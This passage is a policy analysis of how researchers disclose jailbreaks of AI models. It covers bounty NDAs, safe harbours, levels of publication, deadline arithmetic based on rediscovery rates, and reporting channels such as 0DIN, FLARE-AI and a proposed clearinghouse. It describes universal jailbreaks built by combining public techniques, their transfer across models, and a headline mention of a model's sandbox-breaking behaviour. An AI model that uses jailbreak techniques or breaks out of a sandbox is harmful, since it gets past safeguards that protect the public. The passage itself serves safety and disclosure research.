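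A policy can also offer a safe harbour but exclude jailbreaks, which leaves researchers who find them unsure whether it protects them. In its software bounty policy, for example, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over good-faith research that follows the policy, but it alone judges which research qualifies. The policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, yet asks people who find them to send enough detail to reproduce the problem.

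The policy also forbids researchers from exploiting a flaw more than they need to prove that it exists, a rule that fits jailbreaks badly. One harmless demonstration is usually enough for a software flaw, but to prove that a jailbreak is universal, a researcher has to obtain many answers that the safeguards should have blocked. She might reasonably worry that a thorough report would look like misuse.

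Google's policy on prohibited uses includes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Google says this allows academics, journalists and security researchers to report vulnerabilities through its feedback buttons. The exception protects reporting better than having no exception would, but researchers still have no way to describe their methods.

Even if a company offers a clear safe harbour and promises not to sue, a prosecutor could still pursue someone who has collected instructions for a weapon.

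Joining a bounty gives researchers better legal protection, because the developer has authorised the testing in advance. A researcher who won't sign the NDA loses that protection as well as the chance of a prize. Developers could instead authorise vetted researchers to test a model under a narrower agreement that keeps only the dangerous material secret. They could also explicitly extend the safe harbour to jailbreaks by people outside any programme, and state how many harmful answers those people may collect as proof.

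### How to measure deterrence

Piao and colleagues call for research on bug hunters' own experience of AI disclosure policies. To learn whether these policies deter people from applying to bounty programs, such a study would have to include people who never applied. Researchers could recruit them from among people who have published papers on attacking AI models, entrants in public red-teaming contests and active users of bug bounty sites. They should first ask why people didn't apply and mention NDAs only afterwards, since asking about NDAs directly would encourage people to blame them.

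A choice experiment would give more precise answers than a list of complaints. Participants would choose between hypothetical bounties with different prizes, secrecy periods and rules on credit. Suppose they were equally willing to enter a $50,000 bounty with a permanent NDA and a $35,000 bounty that let them describe their work in general terms after the flaw was fixed. The developer would then have to offer $15,000 more in prize money to make the permanent NDA equally attractive. However, people don't always do what they say they would in a survey.

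A randomised trial would test how NDAs affect reporting. A developer would invite qualified people who hadn't applied before and randomly offer each either the current NDA or a narrower one. Both would keep prompts, harmful answers and questions confidential. The narrower one would let participants report a jailbreak privately to governments and other affected companies and, once the developer had repaired it, say that they had found it.

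If 45% accepted the current NDA and 55% accepted the narrower one, the developer would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total of about 780 is close to the 800 applications Anthropic received for its first bounty, so a large company could feasibly run the trial. It couldn't use applicants who had already seen the terms, because people deterred by the NDA wouldn't have applied.

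Universal jailbreaks are too rare for their number to be a good measure of success. If one group found eight and the other four, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time by chance. Acceptance rates, hours of testing and lesser findings would give clearer results. The developer should also compare the past work of people who accepted with that of people who declined, since losing five exceptional attackers could do more damage than losing fifty average ones.

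Participants might compare terms, and those with the stricter NDA might drop out in annoyance. The developer could reduce this problem by choosing one version at random each month and offering it to everyone invited that month. This would take many months, but both companies now run their programmes continuously.

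## When and how findings can be published

Even a narrower NDA would have to specify what a researcher may publish and when. "Publishing a jailbreak" can mean anything from announcing that one exists to posting the prompt along with the model's harmful answers, which would teach an attacker far more.

### Levels of publication

| What the researcher publishes | Main benefit | Main danger | Earliest sensible time |
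|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Users and officials learn that the safeguards can fail | Others start looking for it | After repair, or when a deadline passes |
| Its severity | Readers can tell a serious failure from a trivial one | Attackers learn which flaws are worth finding | With the announcement |
| How long the repair took | Developers have a reason to hurry | Attackers learn which developers are slow | After repair |
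| The general class of technique | Other developers can check their own models | A skilled attacker may reconstruct it | Once every affected developer has had time to act |
| The full prompt | Researchers can reproduce the result and train classifiers on it | Anyone can copy it | Long after repair, if at all |
| The harmful output | Almost none | It helps an attacker whichever model produced it | Never, if it concerns mass-casualty weapons |

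Most of what a government or a customer needs is in the first three rows. FAR.AI's leaderboard works at roughly this level.

Announcing that a model has an unrepaired universal jailbreak carries some risk, because someone who knows one exists may keep searching instead of giving up. The risk is probably small for most models. Testers have found universal jailbreaks in so many of them that a serious attacker would already assume one exists. The risk would be larger for a model in which nobody had yet found one.

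A severity rating is useful only if different graders would give similar ratings, and graders of software flaws have a poor record of agreeing. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which works on the rules for reporting flaws, describes a test of severity scores in the national vulnerability database by the US Commerce Department's inspector general. Independent evaluators were consistent only 12% of the time. Graders of jailbreaks have much less practice, so a researcher should also publish the facts behind a rating, such as how many questions the technique got the model to answer and how much it reduced the model's ability.

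The general class of technique is the hardest row to judge. FAR.AI built its universal jailbreaks by combining simple public techniques, so a skilled attacker might be able to build one after learning only the class. But if the techniques are already public, naming them again doesn't add much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed, and would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret. That seems about right for a widely known technique, but the description of a new one might have to be very vague.

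0DIN, the bounty programme that Mozilla founded in 2024, already publishes some details of jailbreaks and restricts access to others. In one public entry, 0DIN rates a jailbreak's severity as low, lists eleven affected models from seven companies, credits the researcher by name and outlines the technique. The entry dates the report to 13 March 2025 and its publication to 23 July, just over four months later. For another jailbreak, 0DIN offers the full prompts only to customers of its threat feed. These customers can test their own systems without the prompts being made public, but each additional customer could leak them.

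### What software security learned about deadlines

A software vendor that learns of a flaw privately may be slow to repair it, since its customers bear much of the harm from an attack. A publication deadline gives it a reason to hurry. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu model a planner who acts in the public interest and sets how long the flaw stays secret. The planner can't write the repair, but this choice affects how quickly the vendor delivers one and how good it is.

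Deadlines seem to make vendors release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The study used data from SecurityFocus and CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because it communicates with them better than most finders can.

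Publishing a flaw early can speed up the patch and still increase harm. Suppose a patch that would have taken 90 days arrives after 61 because someone published the flaw on the first day. Attackers then have 61 days to exploit a public flaw, instead of 90 days in which it is secret. That is more harmful unless they were likely to find the flaw anyway.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, estimated how likely outsiders are to independently find zero-days, flaws the vendor doesn't know about. It used data on more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still not publicly known, according to Federal Times. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years. In a given year, outsiders independently found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk for the first 90 days at less than 1%. On these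 figures, keeping a flaw secret for a few months adds very little risk.

Exploit lifespans varied widely around the average. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, another quarter lasted a decade or longer, and nothing the researchers checked predicted how long an exploit would last. Severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors patch severe flaws faster, because vendors can prioritise only the flaws they know about.

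The RAND figures may not apply even to most software. Lawfare notes that the dataset is small and may be unusual, and that it measures how often flaws become public, whereas critics of secrecy worry more about a hostile intelligence service that finds the same flaw and says nothing. Ablon also cautioned, in slides for the Black Hat security conference, that the rediscovery rate can change significantly with the period examined. Brown, whose company Exodus sells zero-days, told Motherboard that in his experience their average shelf life was closer to one year, with a maximum of three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*).

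The two estimates give a range for the monthly risk of rediscovery. The low end is about 0.5%, from RAND's 5.7% a year. The high end is about 8%, the share of exploits that would stop working each month if they last one year on average, though routine software upgrades would account for some of those.

Researchers can also put pressure on a vendor without publishing the details. On 16 October 2026, the security firm Calif showed at a conference in Paris that it could take full control of an iPhone 18 Pro, which is the older meaning of "jailbreak" (iTnews, *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*, 2026). The demonstration revealed that the flaws existed and how serious they were, but Calif withheld the technical details. Apple fixed most of the flaws ten days later and credited the firm. The demonstration may have hurried Apple, or Apple may already have been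 working on the repair.

### Where jailbreaks differ

A developer can repair a hosted AI model for everyone at once, which makes publication after a repair safer than it is for much ordinary software. People who use Claude or ChatGPT through the developer's servers get a new classifier without doing anything. Phone owners have to install updates, and some wait longer for them. In October, Apple patched its oldest supported iPhones against a flaw that attackers may already have used, four weeks after it had patched newer ones.

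A software patch can remove a flaw, but retraining a classifier usually only makes a technique fail more often. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If an attacker could try 100 variations, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%. The true chance is probably lower, because real variations would tend to fail together and the failures might get the account banned. Still, publishing the original prompt would give attackers a starting point for making variations.

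Jailbreak techniques also transfer between models. The jailbreak in 0DIN's public entry worked on models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whereas software products from different companies usually have different flaws unless they share code.

Some affected models may have public weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers cannot repair every copy of such a model, so an embargo that lasted until every copy was safe would never end.

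This argument for permanent secrecy is weaker than it first appears. A person with the weights can run the model without external classifiers and may be able to train it to stop refusing, so they need a jailbreak less. Criminals already sell such models. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes a service called Luciferus, advertised in August at $35 to $75 a month. The security company Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it runs on Alibaba's open Qwen models. When Sophos asked for malware, the service supplied code, but the researchers did not run it.

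Keeping jailbreaks of the strongest closed models secret is still worthwhile, because open models can't yet do everything those models can. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due for release four days later. According to *Policy Pulse*, Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 real-world exploit tasks, while leading models achieved it on an average of 20. A jailbreak of a leading model would therefore give an attacker abilities that Kimi K3 couldn't. If open models catch up, keeping such jailbreaks secret will matter less.

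The long lifespans RAND reported also don't fit jailbreaks well. Developers replace their models every few months, so a jailbreak could last 6.9 years only if it kept working on new models. Rediscovery may be much faster, since skilled testers have found some universal jailbreaks within hours or days, but nobody has published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks.

### A worked example

If attackers have a 5% chance of rediscovering a jailbreak each month, a developer that keeps it secret and takes six months to repair it runs a 26.5% risk (1 − 0.95^6) that an attacker finds it first. If a publication deadline makes the developer finish in one month, the risk falls to 5%.

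The danger of a deadline is that the month will end without a repair. Suppose this happens with a share *u* of flaws, that the finder then publishes everything, and that misuse always follows. The overall risk under the deadline is *u* + 0.05(1 − *u*), which is less than the 26.5% risk under secrecy only if *u* is below 22.6%. A developer that fails to repair 10% of flaws in time is therefore safer with a deadline, while one that fails to repair 30% is safer with secrecy.

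The chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw during the five months the deadline saves is also 22.6% (1 − 0.95^5). A deadline is worth setting if the developer is less likely to miss it than attackers are to find the flaw in the time saved.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the rediscovery rate.

| Rediscovery per month | Risk under secrecy (six months) | Risk if repaired by the deadline (one month) | Deadline is safer if fewer than this share remain unrepaired |
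|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about RAND's rate) | 3.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 5% | 22.6% |
| 10% | 46.9% | 10% | 41.0% |
| 20% | 73.8% | 20% | 67.2% |

At RAND's rate, a deadline is justified only if the developer meets it almost every time. For a jailbreak that many people could find within days, a deadline makes sense even if the developer often misses it, because hiding the jailbreak achieves little if attackers will soon have it anyway.

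The other assumptions matter as well. The next table keeps the 5% rate and changes one thing at a time.

| Changed assumption | Deadline is safer if fewer than this share remain unrepaired |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| The deadline shortens the repair to two and a half months, not one | 16% |
| The developer would have needed only two months in secret | 5% |
| Publication does five times as much harm as one rediscovery | 4.3% |
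| Flaws that miss the deadline would have taken two years to repair in secret | 42% |
| After a missed deadline, the finder publishes only limited facts | 75% |

The two-and-a-half-month repair is roughly what Arora and colleagues' result implies. If disclosure makes a patch 2.37 times as likely at any given moment, an average wait of six months falls to about two and a half. The one-month repair in the original example is therefore optimistic by the standards of ordinary software. A company that can retrain a classifier in two weeks could repair the flaw within a month, but it doesn't need a deadline, unlike companies that take months or don't answer reports at all.

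The fivefold figure is an invented estimate of how much more harm a technique does when everyone gets it than when one attacker finds it, and the true ratio could be higher or lower. The ratio matters a great deal for biological weapons, where a single capable reader might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The original example gives secrecy too much credit because it assumes that every secret flaw is repaired within six months. A flaw that is hard to repair in one month may also be hard to repair in six. If the repair took two years, attackers would have a 71% chance of finding the flaw even though it was kept secret.

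A finder has most control over the last assumption. Suppose that when the deadline passes she publishes only the flaw's existence, its severity and the developer's delay, and that this gives attackers an extra 10% chance of finding it. If the developer still finishes in six months, the risk for a late repair rises from 26.5% to 34%, rather than to 100%. Setting a deadline is then safer than setting none, unless the developer misses it more than about three times in four. This works only if the threat of embarrassment hurries a developer as much as the threat of full publication, which nobody has tested for jailbreaks.

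Deadlines are harder to set when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. If four companies share a flaw and each has a 90% chance of repairing it within the month, there is a 34% chance that at least one will miss the deadline. That is well above the 22.6% limit, even though each company's own chance of missing it is only 10%. A finder who wants to publish the technique has to wait for the slowest company.

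### Arrangements between secrecy and full publication

Several arrangements try to get reports to the right people without requiring permanent silence or immediate publication.

| Arrangement | Status | Who pays | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber-jailbreak channel | Open since July 2026 | Anthropic runs it, but researchers earn nothing | No figures found |
| Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum | Agreement in place | Presumably the member companies | No figures found |
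| FLARE-AI | Early version released in July 2026 | Mostly university researchers built it; it isn't a bounty | Tests with researchers before release |
| Independent clearinghouse | Proposal | Participating developers would fund the rewards | None |

Anthropic's channel, which requires no NDA and lets finders publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company, comes closest to coordinated disclosure in software. Neither the company's announcement nor Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a maximum embargo, so a finder and Anthropic could disagree about when to publish. The channel also doesn't pay, so someone who comes across a jailbreak may report it, but probably few people will spend 50 hours looking for one.

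Another advantage of the channel over the biological bounties is that participants can check what counts. Anthropic has published four categories of cyber request, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. Its classifiers should block prohibited and high-risk requests but not every low-risk one. A researcher who gets Fable 5 to find a vulnerability that other models can also find hasn't necessarily jailbroken it. Publishing such a detailed list would be riskier in biology, because it might show attackers which topics experts fear most.

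The Frontier Model Forum's agreement can help when a technique transfers between its members' models, but it does nothing for companies outside the Forum.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that lets a researcher send one report to several organisations. They first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations and only three allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53.

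FLARE-AI's form has between 17 and 30 fields, depending on the kind of flaw, and only six are compulsory. The researcher can download the finished report and handle it herself, or have the tool send it to developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC and databases of AI incidents. That would save a lot of work for someone whose jailbreak affects seven companies, though the tool can't make a developer respond. But a biological jailbreak that still works shouldn't go to an incident database, and every additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. It would be safer to send the full prompt only to the affected developers and a summary to everyone else.

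Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, have outside specialists check the models' answers, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the finder publish with credit and pay her from a fund that the developers supply. The proposal is modeled on CERT/CC. Arora and colleagues found that vendors respond faster when CERT/CC is involved, which gives some reason to think the clearinghouse would help.

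A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many of the leading models, which would make it an obvious target for spies and criminals. It could reduce the danger by deleting harmful answers after grading and storing prompts separately from the names of the models they work on. A clearinghouse that depends on developers for funding may also hesitate to embarrass them when they miss a deadline, so developers would need to commit the money several years in advance, or governments would have to provide some of it.

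Publication can also lead to legal trouble that ordinary safe-harbour promises don't cover. In July 2026, a US federal judge ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology and a researcher to take down an article and code for an iPhone flaw that Apple can't patch. The material had already been public for five weeks, so the order could not recall any copies people had made. Magnet Forensics, a former client of the researcher, claimed that the exploit came from its trade secrets, while Paradigm Shift said the research was independent. *Policy Pulse* points out that safe harbours deal with anti-hacking laws, not contracts or trade secrets. A bounty participant who later published a similar jailbreak could face the same dispute over where it came from.

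### Pliny the Liberator's decision to withhold

In July 2026, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but decided not to release it, apparently because he worried that publishing it would lead to model bans. The government's order a month earlier, which the programmer Willison (2026) called "nuts", had taken Fable 5 away from all its users, so Pliny's fear was reasonable.

Pliny had behaved very differently a year earlier, when OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models in August 2025. He announced almost immediately that he had jailbroken them, although OpenAI was offering $500,000 in a red-teaming challenge. Dataconomy (2025) contrasts his public announcement with the private report he could have made. Even after a private report, OpenAI couldn't have recalled the models.

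No independent test of the July claim is known, and no developer appears to have confirmed it. It is unclear whether Pliny gave the technique to the affected companies. His announcement covered the first two rows of the table of levels, that a flaw exists and that it is severe, but readers had only his word for either. His record makes the claim plausible, though Anthropic had disputed his June claim about Fable 5.

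By December, the claim had become harder to check because newer models had superseded the ones Pliny named. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, though Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Because of these changes, a technique that worked in July might now fail or work better. A tester would also have to confirm which model had replied, since Fable 5.2, like Fable 5, passes blocked requests to another model.

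Pliny could have made his claim easier to verify without revealing the technique. A researcher can publish a cryptographic hash of a prompt, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. If she releases the prompt years later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that she had the prompt when she published the hash. The hash doesn't show that the prompt worked, so she would also need someone trusted, such as the UK institute, to run it on the model at the time and publish the result.

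Withholding a jailbreak protects people only while nobody else finds it. If Pliny told no developer and nobody fixed the flaw by accident, attackers would have a 23% chance of finding it between July and December, using the invented rate of 5% a month.
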